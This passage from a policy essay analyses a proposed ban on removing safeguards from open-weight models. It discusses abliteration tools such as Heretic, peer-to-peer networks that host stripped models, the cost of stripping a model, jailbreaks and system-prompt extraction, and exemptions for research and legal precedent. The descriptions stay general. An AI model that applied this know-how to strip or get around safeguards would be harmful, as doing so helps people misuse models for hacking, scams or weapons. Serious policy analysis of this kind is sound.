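MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, quotes and disputes Peng's argument in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. MacCarthy compares it to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and replies that governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child pornography while accepting that some people will break the law. MacCarthy also denies that a banned model would necessarily be easy to get. People would have to download it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft,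 and a US ban could cover all of these. MacCarthy argues that the model would still exist, but ordinary companies would avoid it as they avoid the dark web.

Peng and MacCarthy were arguing about dangerous open-weight models in general, and MacCarthy's position is harder to defend for stripped models. If every website deleted a banned model, a newcomer would have to find someone with an old copy, but if they deleted only the stripped versions of GLM-5.3, the newcomer could still lawfully download the original and strip it.

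MacCarthy's argument is stronger for large models. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up about 160 gigabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary home computer. Most people who want to run it have to rent hardware, which leaves a record of who paid. But cloud companies don't normally check which models their customers run, so they would have to start checking or wait for a tip from investigators.

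Small models don't have this limitation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can monitor them. The paper also argues that restrictions push people toward foreign providers and informal channels, where there is less oversight. Its evidence comes from related areas. One network smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months, and in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These figures show that people evade restrictions, but not how many others comply, though a model is much easier to smuggle than a chip.

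MacCarthy accepts that foreign hosts and users are the main gap in enforcement. An American takedown order would not bind Chinese sites such as ModelScope. MacCarthy proposes cooperation, above all with China, which already works with the United States against child pornography networks and online scam centers. The United States could also refuse market access to models that don't meet its safety rules. A narrow agreement is plausible, since China drafted its own export limits on AI hacking tools in October. But it would have to cover versions of Chinese models that are legal in China even with their safeguards removed, and neither government has proposed that.

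### Copies that survive a takedown

When one website bans a class of models, users can move them to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models of real people, under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organized on Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them again to Hugging Face. Payment companies changed Civitai's policy without any new law, so they could be useful for putting pressure on sellers. But Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed the models, and users learned from the announcement which ones to save. A statute that took effect months after its passage would give people more time.

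A ban covering both websites would have blocked that move, but users could turn to peer-to-peer networks such as BitTorrent, in which people download a file from each other's computers. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* promises links to open models that "can never be taken down" and lists more than 669,000 eligible models. Park's *LibreAGI* (2026) examines a smaller, members-only site of that name. On November 30 its public catalog had 33 models, 23 of them abliterated. Members earn credit for sharing files, and they earn four times the basic rate if theirs is the only copy left.

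LibreAGI would be hard to investigate. Its website doesn't name the operator, the application form doesn't ask for an email address, and the site says it doesn't store the network addresses of people who share files. If a court closed the site, another could rebuild the network from the public catalog. But people who exchange files over BitTorrent can generally see each other's network addresses, so an officer who joined could record them, although members can hide theirs.

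These networks are still weak substitutes for Hugging Face. Pirate Face showed seven people sharing Qwen3.8-27B, which has apparently been downloaded 7.3 million times from Hugging Face, and only one sharing the 765-gigabyte DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Both networks also depend on Hugging Face for their material, since Pirate Face accepts only models that are already there and LibreAGI requires files that match a public Hugging Face repository. If Hugging Face quickly removed new stripped models, it would cut off both networks' supply until the operators changed their rules. They could do that easily, but nobody knows how many users would follow. The source repositories behind LibreAGI's catalog were all still online on December 1, so neither Park's findings nor the site's promises show how well LibreAGI would work as a replacement.

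A takedown can't remove models that people have already downloaded, just as the studios' court victory couldn't remove the copies of the DVD program DeCSS that people already had. Downloaded models should become less useful for hacking as companies fix the flaws these models can exploit and newer models overtake them. Their usefulness for making pathogens should decline less, because a correct method keeps working. A ban passed now would therefore do more about hacking with future models than about any dangerous biological knowledge in today's models.

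### Determined experts and casual users

A removal ban would barely slow down a determined expert. Vonk, drawing on Anthropic's report, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service can afford that and do the work in private, so it doesn't need to download a model whose safeguards someone else has removed. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from offering the results to everyone through Hugging Face.

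Reducing casual access is a more realistic aim. A supply ban could close businesses like Abliteration and remove stripped models from the website where most people would look first. Anyone who still wanted a large stripped model would need the $1,200, some skill and rented hardware. A ban would do less to limit access to small models as long as free removal tools are available. Michigan Public reports that a user on a cybercrime forum asked how to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic. Weidmann is already working to keep Heretic available if websites take down abliterated models.

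Nobody has measured how much harm this extra effort would prevent. People who give up after one failed search are probably less capable of a complicated attack than those who keep looking, so the ban would mostly stop the less dangerous users. But simple attacks can also kill people. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, worries that a cheerful model stripped of its safeguards could encourage isolated people to build a bomb. Someone like that may well use whichever model is easiest to find, and an ordinary model that refused would at least not encourage them.

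## What would a ban do to research?

Universities and established companies would obey a removal ban even if nobody enforced it, so its effect on research would depend almost entirely on the exemptions. Section 1201 of copyright law is a useful precedent because it has restricted computer security research since 1998. Congress wrote exemptions for this research into the original law, but researchers found them too narrow, and the government has since widened them several times.

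### Work that needs a model without refusals

Developers remove safeguards to find out how dangerous a model could become after release. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even that version fell short of the level OpenAI's safety policy classes as high risk. A ban could easily exempt developers working on their own models, but that exemption would not cover Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, which a competitor made.

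Other researchers break safeguards to check whether they hold. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined two published methods for making refusals survive later training, and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. The methods' inventors had reported much better results. If the law let only the inventor of a defense attack it, developers would rely on defenses that don't work.

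Research on how refusal works inside a model is harder to separate from stripping out safeguards. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues made the discovery behind abliteration and tested it on 13 open-weight chat models, which then largely stopped refusing. The work advanced understanding of refusal, but hobbyists also turned the published method into tools.

Companies also need examples of harmful answers to train content filters. Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, classifies requests and replies as safe or unsafe. Meta trained it on replies that complied with harmful requests and replies that refused them, and generated both with an internal version of Llama. A small firm with no internal models might well use an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

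Finally, police and counterterrorism staff can use stripped models to simulate what an attacker would get, as NCITE did for Congress. Tech Against Terrorism's pilot had a similar purpose but used models that other people had already stripped.

### Felten and Sklyarov

In September 2000, a music industry group, the Secure Digital Music Initiative, invited the public to try to break several technologies for protecting recordings. Four were watermarks, faint signals hidden in the sound. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, led a team that reported defeating all four. The team gave up the prize money, which required confidentiality, and planned to present a paper in April 2001.

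A lawyer for the record companies' trade group then warned Felten in a letter that publication could expose the team to legal action under the DMCA. The researchers withdrew the paper, and in June they sued for a ruling that they could publish. The industry replied that it had never intended to sue them, and the team presented its work at another conference in August. A judge dismissed the case in November because no live dispute remained. The letter delayed the paper by about four months, and no court decided whether the threat had a legal basis.

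Dmitry Sklyarov's case went much further. He worked for ElcomSoft, a Russian company that sold a program for removing restrictions from Adobe's e-books. In July 2001 he described the weaknesses of such books at a hacker conference in Las Vegas, and the FBI arrested him soon afterwards. He was charged over the sale of the program, which was legal in Russia, not for the talk. He spent about three weeks in jail and could not go home until December, when prosecutors agreed to drop the charges against him in return for his testimony. A jury acquitted ElcomSoft a year later.

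The researchers didn't lose either case, but both cases would make a university's lawyers nervous. A removal ban with criminal penalties could have the same effect, especially on foreign researchers who attend American conferences.

### The exemptions Congress wrote

Section 1201 already had an exemption for encryption research when Felten received the letter. It covers people who study flaws in encryption to advance knowledge or develop products. The researcher must have obtained the encrypted copy lawfully, need to break the encryption for the research, and first make a good-faith effort to get permission, though they don't have to receive it. A court may also consider whether they have suitable training or employment, how they spread their results, and whether they told the copyright owner about them.

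The exemption fitted Felten's work badly because a watermark hides a signal in a recording and doesn't scramble the recording. Other researchers objected that they couldn't predict how a court would weigh their qualifications or where they chose to publish. An independent researcher with no degree could have a weaker defense than a professor who did the same experiment.

A second exemption, for security testing, protects someone who looks for a flaw in a computer or network with the permission of its owner or operator. That works for a consultant hired by a bank, but not for a researcher who suspects that a company's product is unsafe and expects the company to refuse permission. The testing must also comply with other laws, such as those against computer hacking.

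If a legislature copied the permission rule into a ban on removing safeguards, someone who runs an open-weight model at home could authorize themselves, because they own the computer. If the law instead required the developer's permission, the developer could refuse anyone likely to embarrass it.

### Asking again every three years

Congress expected gaps, so it also set up a process for temporary exemptions. Supporters of an exemption file a petition and submit evidence, opponents respond, and the Copyright Office may hold hearings. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, consults a Commerce Department agency and makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who decides. An exemption lasts three years. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) counts two exemptions in the first round in 2000 and recommends more than two dozen for 2024, including one for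 good-faith security research.

People who want an exemption must show that the ban on circumvention is probably hindering lawful uses of copyrighted works, or probably will within three years. The evidence must be "real, tangible, and concrete", and inconvenience is not enough. This standard is hard for researchers to meet, because they rarely keep records of projects they decided not to start.

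Since 2018 the Copyright Office has made it easier to renew an exemption, but anyone who wants to widen one must petition again. Opponents can also contest a renewal. In the current round they objected to the exemption for repairing medical devices, so its supporters must now make their case from the beginning.

Another limit on the Librarian's power matters more for AI. The Librarian can suspend section 1201's ban on breaking access controls, but not its bans on supplying the tools to do it. A researcher with an exemption may therefore break an access control, but nobody gains the right to sell them a tool for it. The permanent exemptions are more generous, and the one for encryption research lets a researcher share tools with collaborators. The Librarian's temporary exemptions also can't release anyone from a contract or another law.

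If a removal ban worked this way, a university with skilled programmers could remove the safeguards from models itself. Tech Against Terrorism would also be allowed to, but lawful websites would no longer host the ready-made models it used. Another laboratory that wanted to check Tech Against Terrorism's results might not be able to get the same file.

### The 2024 request for AI research

Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. The security company HackerOne, the policy group OpenPolicy, the industry group Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics supported the request and asked the Office to widen it to cover "trustworthiness" research. This includes research on discrimination, sexual images, copyright infringement and other harmful outputs.

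An association of app developers, groups representing copyright owners, and the organizations that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs opposed the proposal as too broad. The disc-encryption groups warned that it could cover DVD players, because manufacturers were adding AI to them.

The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to the Office in April 2024 to stress the value of research into whether AI systems are trustworthy and safe. Karpan (2024), in *Clarify DMCA Carveout For AI Research, DOJ Says*, described the letter as "some support" for the proposal. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which supported the requesters, goes further, saying the department called for specific legal protections. Senator Mark Warner also wrote in support of the research.

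The Register recommended refusing the request in October 2024, but called the research valuable and probably lawful under copyright. The first reason was that Section 1201 was not the main obstacle to the research. The researchers were studying models on companies' servers, and a company can close a researcher's account even if the law protects the researcher.

The second reason was that the researchers' methods probably did not count as circumvention. The U.S. Copyright Office considered the barriers they had described one at a time:

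- **Accounts.** A researcher who opens a new account after a ban still logs in with a valid password. This may break the company's terms, but most courts have held that it is not circumvention. Hacking the login system could be.
- **Rate limits.** These restrict how often a user can send requests. They require the user to wait, whereas an access control requires the user to supply something, such as a password. A program that spaces out its requests is mostly obeying the limit.
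- **Refusals and filters.** A user doesn't need a code to get past them, since an almost endless variety of ordinary requests already gets an answer. The system processes a jailbreak like any other request.
- **Fine-tuning.** Safety training is unlikely to be an effective access control, partly because harmless fine-tuning can weaken it by accident.

The Register also worried that an unnecessary exemption might imply that everyone outside it was breaking the law. A removal ban with a narrow research exemption would, by design, make it illegal for anyone outside the exemption to remove safeguards.

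The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, supported the research exemption. It agreed with most of the legal analysis but thought that one kind of jailbreak could be circumvention. Companies often give a model hidden instructions and train it not to reveal them, and the agency argued that a researcher who tricks the model into revealing them has bypassed an access control. The Register disagreed. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records that the Librarian adopted the Register's recommendation in full.

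The requesters treated the refusal as a partial victory. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that researchers now had an official document to cite if a company threatened them over a jailbreak. But the document is not an exemption, and researchers could still face claims under hacking law or for breaking encryption.

The Copyright Office decided in 2024 that fine-tuning away a model's refusals was probably outside existing anti-circumvention law. That decision would be of little use to researchers under a removal ban, which would be written to forbid such fine-tuning. Those who didn't need an exemption in 2024 would then need one.

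Petitions for the next round of exemptions closed on August 24, 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office has sorted the requests for new or wider ones into ten classes, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The Office's summary of the proceeding does not mention AI research. The first comments are due on December 7, opponents have until February 22, 2027, and new exemptions would begin in October 2027.

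### How much research has the law deterred?

The best evidence is individual cases, including Felten's four-month delay. In 2001 the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that Intel's system for encrypting digital video had serious flaws, but he withheld the details because he feared liability when visiting the United States. Another team published a similar break within months, so the public lost little. In 2005 J. Alex Halderman, a graduate student working with Felten, discovered that the copy protection on some Sony BMG music CDs exposed buyers' computers to attack. The two withheld the finding for several weeks while they consulted lawyers, and people kept playing the discs during that time.

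These cases show that the law delayed some useful work, but not how much it prevented overall. Section 1201 took effect nationwide, so there was no comparable group of American researchers who were not subject to it.

The evidence on AI research is weaker. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that researchers postpone projects, share results only with close contacts, or choose less offensive subjects to avoid trouble. They base this on informal discussions with each other and their colleagues, who would benefit from the protections they propose. The Hacking Policy Council (2024) argued that the many signatures on an open letter made deterrence highly likely. Signatures are good evidence of concern, but people who are concerned about a law may still carry on working.

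The Copyright Office looked for specific projects that researchers had abandoned because of Section 1201 and found none. In two cases, people testing AI models had trouble with a company's rules and did not blame copyright law. Researchers in one study left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main experiments, partly because repeated jailbreak attempts got their account suspended. In the other case, Midjourney repeatedly banned an artist who was testing whether its image model copied films, and the artist finished the project with new accounts.

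The Office also found no example of Section 1201 hindering research on open models. According to one study in its record, independent testers had concentrated on Meta's models because they could download the weights and work without risking their accounts. A removal ban would therefore have its largest effect on open models, where independent research is now easiest. It would probably deter more people than Section 1201 does, because it would clearly apply to removing a model's safeguards.

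### Who should qualify for an exemption?

An exemption could protect anyone who acts in good faith. The Justice Department defined good faith in 2022 for deciding whether to bring hacking charges. Its definition covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety. Longpre and colleagues extend the definition from security flaws to any unwanted behavior in an AI system.

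A second design would **license researchers**. Longpre and colleagues propose a voluntary version in which AI companies let trusted universities or nonprofits decide whose accounts to protect. They want outsiders to choose because companies may favor people they know. A statute could use similar institutions to vet people who want to remove safeguards from models.

A third option would require **advance permission** for each project. A regulator would see what the researcher planned to do and how they would store the model, but approval takes time. The 2024 round of copyright exemptions took about 16 months from the first notice to the decision. If approval took that long, an open-weight model would probably be obsolete before the researcher could test it.

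Britain has chosen a fourth design, **authorized testers**, for its offense covering AI tools that generate child abuse images. Creating such an image is a crime, so developers could not check whether their models would generate one without risking prosecution. In November 2025 the government announced that ministers would be able to authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests under safeguards.

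The designs would treat three applicants quite differently: a university laboratory, a skilled researcher with no employer, and a firm that calls itself a testing company and sells access to models stripped of their safeguards.

| Design | University laboratory | Unaffiliated researcher | "Testing company" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good faith | Protected if it handles the model carefully | Protected, but may have to prove it in court | Depends on its customers and precautions |
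| Licensed researchers | Likely to get a license | Needs an institution willing to vouch for them | Must pass vetting and can lose its license |
| Advance permission | Protected after a wait | Protected after a wait, with no staff to do the paperwork | Protected only for approved projects |
| Authorized testers | Protected if the government selects it | Probably excluded | Excluded unless the government selects it |

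Unaffiliated researchers may do important work. Arditi, the lead author of the refusal study, listed no institution on the paper, and would have needed a sponsor before starting under a system that licensed only universities and companies. The study's finding helps developers understand why their safeguards fail, though people who blame the paper for abliteration might see the sponsor requirement as an advantage.

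Testing companies are the main problem with a good-faith rule. A firm like Abliteration can truthfully say that many of its customers are security professionals, and its own purpose may be honest even if one customer's is not. A court would have to look at the firm's practices, such as whether it verifies customers' identities, limits their use of the model and keeps records. Abliteration's advertised policy of retaining no data by default would count against it.

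The British design handles that firm well because the firm's description of itself gives it no protection. The design works for abuse images partly because few people need to generate them, so a short list of testers may be enough. But thousands of people study language models, and a ministry that had to approve each of them would either take a long time or give applications little scrutiny.

The most practical exemption would probably treat private work and supply differently. A good-faith rule is enough for someone who strips a model on their own computer and keeps it there, since the police would rarely find out and a stricter rule would mostly burden honest people. Anyone who supplies stripped models to others would need a license and would have to check that the recipients also qualify. The university could then share a model with another laboratory, Tech Against Terrorism could obtain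 one lawfully, and the testing company would have to vet its customers. The drafters would also have to decide whether publishing a method, as Arditi did, counts as supplying a tool. Felten's lawsuit ended before a court ruled on a similar question about copyright.

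## Could a ban spread beyond its purpose, and would free-speech law limit it?

A removal ban could spread well beyond weapons and terrorism if it protected every refusal a developer trains into a model. Copyright's anti-circumvention law spread similarly, since Congress passed it to protect films, music and software from piracy and manufacturers later used it against people who repair tractors. The First Amendment's free-speech protections would rule out some versions of a removal ban. But they have done little to protect people who repair things from that law, so legislators would have to rely mostly on careful drafting to keep a ban narrow.

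### From films to tractors

Software is a copyrighted work, so Section 1201 came to cover the locks on ordinary products once manufacturers put software in them. *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (Pillard, 2024), a federal appeals court opinion, lists smartphones, cars, insulin pumps and home appliances among the devices that now contain locked software.

A farmer whose tractor breaks down may have to get past such a lock to read a fault code or make the tractor accept a new part. Doing so can violate the act ban even though the farmer owns the tractor and pirates nothing. Nathan Proctor, who runs the right-to-repair campaign at the consumer group U.S. PIRG, wrote in TechNation that companies making products "from tablets to tractors" sometimes use "a quirk in copyright law" to stop owners from repairing them.

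The Librarian of Congress has dealt with this by granting exemptions one product at a time. The Librarian exempted the repair of cars and tractors in 2015 and of medical equipment in 2021. The law firm Finnegan lists two more exemptions from 2024, one for repairing commercial food equipment in shops and restaurants and one for retrieving operating data from vehicles, including farm vehicles. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the Register of Copyrights declined to extend the food equipment exemption to industrial devices in general, although NTIA had supported industrial repair. A technician may therefore break the lock on a restaurant's ice cream machine to repair it, but has no such exemption for a machine in a car factory.

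The exemptions have become numerous and very specific. The Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024) records 38 petitions to renew exemptions in that round and 11 for new or wider ones. The exemption for short film excerpts has six parts, covering documentaries, noncommercial videos, e-books, classrooms, open online courses and media literacy programs. Another exemption let people with physical disabilities break the locks on video games so that they could play with alternative controls. It lapsed because nobody petitioned to renew it, and nobody had to show that it did any harm.

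Defenders of the system can reasonably reply that, as Pillard points out, an exemption tells people in advance what is legal, while someone who relies on copyright's fair use defense may need a trial to find out. Exemptions also help everyone in the same position, including people who never petitioned. But repairers need an exemption only because the law covers activities that have little to do with piracy. Even with an exemption, a farmer who can't program may be unable to buy a tool for breaking the lock.

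Anti-circumvention law spread beyond its purpose because it protects whatever lock a manufacturer chooses. A lock that stops pirates from copying software gets the same protection as one that forces owners to use the manufacturer's dealers for repairs. Courts refused to protect a garage-door opener in *Chamberlain* and a toner cartridge in *Lexmark*, but the D.C. Circuit noted that no other appeals court had adopted *Chamberlain*'s requirement of a link to copyright infringement (Pillard, 2024). The Clean Air Act avoids this problem because a truck maker can't turn any feature it likes into a protected emission control.

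### The retraining of DeepSeek R1

If a removal ban protected whatever restrictions a developer had trained into a model, it would give private content policies the force of law. DeepSeek's R1 is the best test case. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "global" censorship that most developers' models share, such as refusing to explain how to build a bomb, from "local" censorship that reflects one developer's policies, such as refusing to discuss the history of Tiananmen Square.

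To isolate the local kind, the researchers collected questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. They discarded any question that at least one of three other models flagged as unsafe and, of the rest, kept those that R1 censored. About 10,030 questions in English remained.

When asked about the significance of Tiananmen Square, R1 refused to answer and described itself as an assistant designed to give "helpful and harmless responses". A political refusal can therefore look exactly like a safety refusal. But only 2.7% of the censored answers were refusals. The rest were stock answers favorable to China, such as that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. A statute that protected only refusals would not cover most of this censorship, while one that protected every trained-in restriction might make it illegal to remove the stock answers too.

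In 2025 the American AI company Perplexity retrained R1 and published the new weights. Its model card, *R1 1776*, states that the purpose was "to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship". According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, experts identified about 300 topics censored in China. The company then collected 40,000 questions on those topics, produced factual answers in R1's style of reasoning, and fine-tuned the model on them.

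Perplexity tested the retrained model on about 1,000 questions. The original R1 censored its answers to about 85% of sensitive questions, and the retrained version censored none. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet censored about 5%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o censored none. Retraining barely affected the model's other abilities. The largest change was on a set of competition math problems, where its score fell from 80.96% to 79.8%.

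Few people outside China would want to punish this, and DeepSeek's license allowed it. But a broad removal ban would forbid it, because Perplexity deliberately removed restrictions that the developer had trained in and gave the altered model to the public. A good motive would not have helped without an exemption, so Perplexity, like the tractor owners, would have had to ask the government for permission to do something the law was never meant to stop.

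A rule that left political subjects unprotected would also be hard to apply, because dangerous requests can mention politics. Naseh and colleagues examined an older set of 1,156 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them. Many were harmful requests that happened to be set in China. Perplexity's model card for R1 1776 reports tests of political questions, math and reasoning, but no tests of whether the model still refused to help with weapons. R1 1776 may therefore have accidentally lost some refusals that almost everyone would want to keep.

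### Weidmann's objection

Weidmann, who wrote the removal tool Heretic, says that a few companies' control over what models may output creates "a stifling intellectual climate". Michigan Public also reports his view that a model is a tool for finding and processing information, like a search engine, and that criminals will use it as they use other tools. Another worry is that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power "forever".

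DeepSeek's R1 model supports the complaint about control. People who dislike a developer's choices can now change them, but a broad ban would bind everyone who downloaded the model to those choices. The choices may not be the developer's own, since *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* notes that China requires AI companies to uphold "Core Socialist Values". An American ban on removing safeguards could therefore enforce Chinese censorship against an American company.

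The best reply to the worry that a ban would spread is that the statute can list narrow harms, such as weapons that could kill large numbers of people. The legislature would then decide what to protect, and a developer's views on politics, pornography or violent fiction would have no legal force. Perplexity, for example, could retrain R1 freely. Preventing models from helping with nerve agents would do little harm to intellectual life.

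This reply addresses most of the complaint about private control, but not the complaint about power. Governments and AI companies would still have unrestricted models for research and defense, while the public would not. That seems acceptable for a very short list of subjects, since most people already accept that only two laboratories in the world may keep smallpox virus. It becomes less acceptable with each subject legislators add.

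### Four limits on spread

A **closed list** would name the protected subjects in the statute, and only new legislation could extend it. A company or an agency could not add subjects, but a legislature under public pressure still could. The chatbot offense that the House of Lords approved in March 2026 already covered content ranging from terrorism to eating disorders.

A novelist who uses abliteration to get violent scenes will probably also remove the model's refusals on nerve agents. A closed list would protect the novelist only if the offense required that the person aim to weaken refusals on a listed subject. Perplexity's work suggests that a company can retrain a model on selected topics, but that took far more effort than running Heretic.

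A drafter could also require a **link to serious harm**, as federal law does for bomb-making instructions. Since 1999, section 842(p) of Title 18 has forbidden people to teach others how to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent crime, or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. A removal ban with the same condition would spare nearly all honest users, but it would rarely apply to someone who publicly posts a model with its safeguards removed.

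A compromise would require prosecutors to prove that the supplier knew the model gave serious help with a listed harm. They could do so by testing the model and reading the supplier's own description of it, without having to find anyone who had used it. Legislators should write this link to a listed harm into the statute, because judges may not read it in themselves.

**Expiry dates** would make supporters of the ban keep producing evidence for it. Each protected subject could lapse after five years unless the legislature voted to keep it. Under copyright law, repair campaigners have to keep producing evidence instead, because their exemptions from the permanent ban expire.

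An expiry date is risky because nobody can undo the effects of a lapse. If protection for biological weapons safeguards lapsed for a month during a political dispute, people could lawfully post models with those safeguards removed, and the copies would remain after the law was restored. An expiry date is safer for safeguards against hacking, since old models become less useful for hacking.

The last option is to protect only **safeguards that a regulator has approved**, as the Clean Air Act effectively does for emission controls. A developer's content policy would then have no legal force on its own. But a regulator free to choose which subjects safeguards cover could approve restrictions that suit the party in power, a risk that China's rules for AI companies illustrate. Approval is much safer when combined with a closed list of harms, so that the regulator decides only whether a safeguard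 against a listed harm works.

If legislators could adopt only one of these limits, the closed list would probably do the most good, because it is the only one that would clearly have spared Perplexity without depending on a prosecutor's judgment, a vote or a regulator.

### When code counts as speech

A free-speech challenge to a removal ban would raise the questions of whether the First Amendment covers AI models and removal software and, if so, how strictly courts should review the ban. Laws that depend on a message's content face strict scrutiny, which most fail because the government must show that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. If a law restricts speech only incidentally, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and to restrict speech no more than necessary.

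The first major cases concerned encryption. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a military export, so publishing it online could require a license. Daniel Bernstein, an academic who had written an encryption program, wanted to publish its source code (the form of a program that people write and read). In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit ruled for him because cryptographers used source code to explain and test their ideas. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never reheard it, so the ruling doesn't bind other judges.

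Peter Junger, a professor who wanted to post encryption code on a website, got a broader ruling from the Sixth Circuit in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. They held that the First Amendment protects source code, then sent the case back to the lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny to the export rules.

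In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the appeal over the DVD program DeCSS, the Second Circuit accepted that programmers can communicate with each other through code, including object code, the form that a computer runs. Corley still lost under intermediate scrutiny. The law applied to DeCSS because the program could make a computer decrypt a DVD, an ability the judges held was not speech.

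In 2022 the D.C. Circuit followed similar reasoning in *Green v. Department of Justice*. Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who studies security flaws, wanted to sell a book about getting around access controls. Andrew Huang, an inventor, wanted to sell a device that would let people save and edit protected video streams. The court ruled against Huang because his device would have defeated nearly every protection on streamed video. Green lost because the supply ban didn't cover his book, so he didn't need protection from it.

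That ruling is reassuring for researchers like Arditi, whose paper on refusals led to abliteration. If a removal ban used Section 1201's wording, a paper explaining a method would probably not count as a removal tool, though working software published with it might.

In 2024 the D.C. Circuit rejected a broader argument that Section 1201 was invalid as a whole. It held that breaking a lock is conduct that doesn't in itself express anything, and compared selling circumvention tools to selling lock picks for breaking into bookstores, which isn't speech even if the burglar wants to read. It also held that repairing a smart alarm clock is "not expressive conduct", so the First Amendment didn't stop copyright law from extending to people who break the clock's lock to fix it.

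The judges left open a narrower challenge, saying that someone might plausibly argue that a particular exemption favors certain content or viewpoints, which would trigger strict scrutiny. A ban on removing safeguards could invite that argument if it let journalists but not novelists use stripped models.

### The ruling on gun files

The most recent major decision concerns files for printing guns. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give its residents digital files that "may be used" to program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part, unless the recipient is a licensed or registered manufacturer. Defense Distributed, a Texas company whose published designs include a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator, sued over the law.

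On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Krause (2026) explains that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. Judges must consider what type of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what the code communicates, if anything. The ability to convey an idea isn't enough. Krause borrows a scholar's example that nobody has a right to kick someone in the shins, even though doing so is an excellent way to communicate the concept.

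Defense Distributed lost because its complaint didn't explain which files the law covered or what they expressed. The trial judge had given the company a chance to add this information, and it declined. The court did not decide whether gun files are speech.

The court did reject the company's claim that the words "may be used" were too vague, reasoning that the statute covers a narrow group of files and one function, regardless of a file's other uses. A removal ban limited to a short list of subjects could benefit from that reasoning, since a stripped model's other uses, such as translating letters, would not make the law vague. But a file either can or can't program a printer to make a gun part, while a model's refusals depend on how a request is worded. A ban that relied on a vague phrase such as "reduces safety" would be much harder to defend.

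Commentators disagree about who gained from the decision. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) says the ruling improves technology companies' chances because the court confirmed that code can be speech. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law journal article, calls the ruling "a new obstacle", and it is one for publishers, who must now show what their code expresses.

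The Supreme Court could still change the rule. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Court to take the case, arguing that the Third Circuit had created a split among the appeals courts and that the First Amendment should cover communicative code "without more". New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The request was still pending in early December.

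### Are weights speech?

None of these cases involved an AI model. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, because people write, read and discuss them in ordinary programming languages. They argue that it probably doesn't protect the model's weights, which are instructions to a machine, like object code. Nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one, and even specialists largely can't explain what they do.

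They compare a model to a skyscraper, which has both functional and expressive features. A city can regulate the elevator shafts and fire exits without violating the architect's freedom of expression. They conclude that a government could require approval before a company releases a model's weights, much as regulators approve aircraft and drugs before sale.

Mark and Scher's use of *Bernstein* is weaker than the rest of their argument. They write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code, but Krause notes that the court expressed no opinion because it had no evidence about object code's expressive uses. In *Corley*, by contrast, the court presumed that the First Amendment covered object code. The Third Circuit's new test helps Mark and Scher more, because it depends on whether a person is communicating with another person or with a machine.

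That test could also give different results for the same file. A researcher who posts a stripped model with a paper, so that colleagues can check a finding about refusals, is communicating with them to some extent. A company that sells access to the model has a weaker free-speech claim.

The best opposing argument, which Mark and Scher also discuss, is that nobody can separate a language model's function from expression because its function, unlike an elevator shaft's, is to produce expression. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text people create with a model, and a law that limits the model also limits what people can write with it. Courts have protected the means of producing speech before. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell mainly on a few large newspapers.

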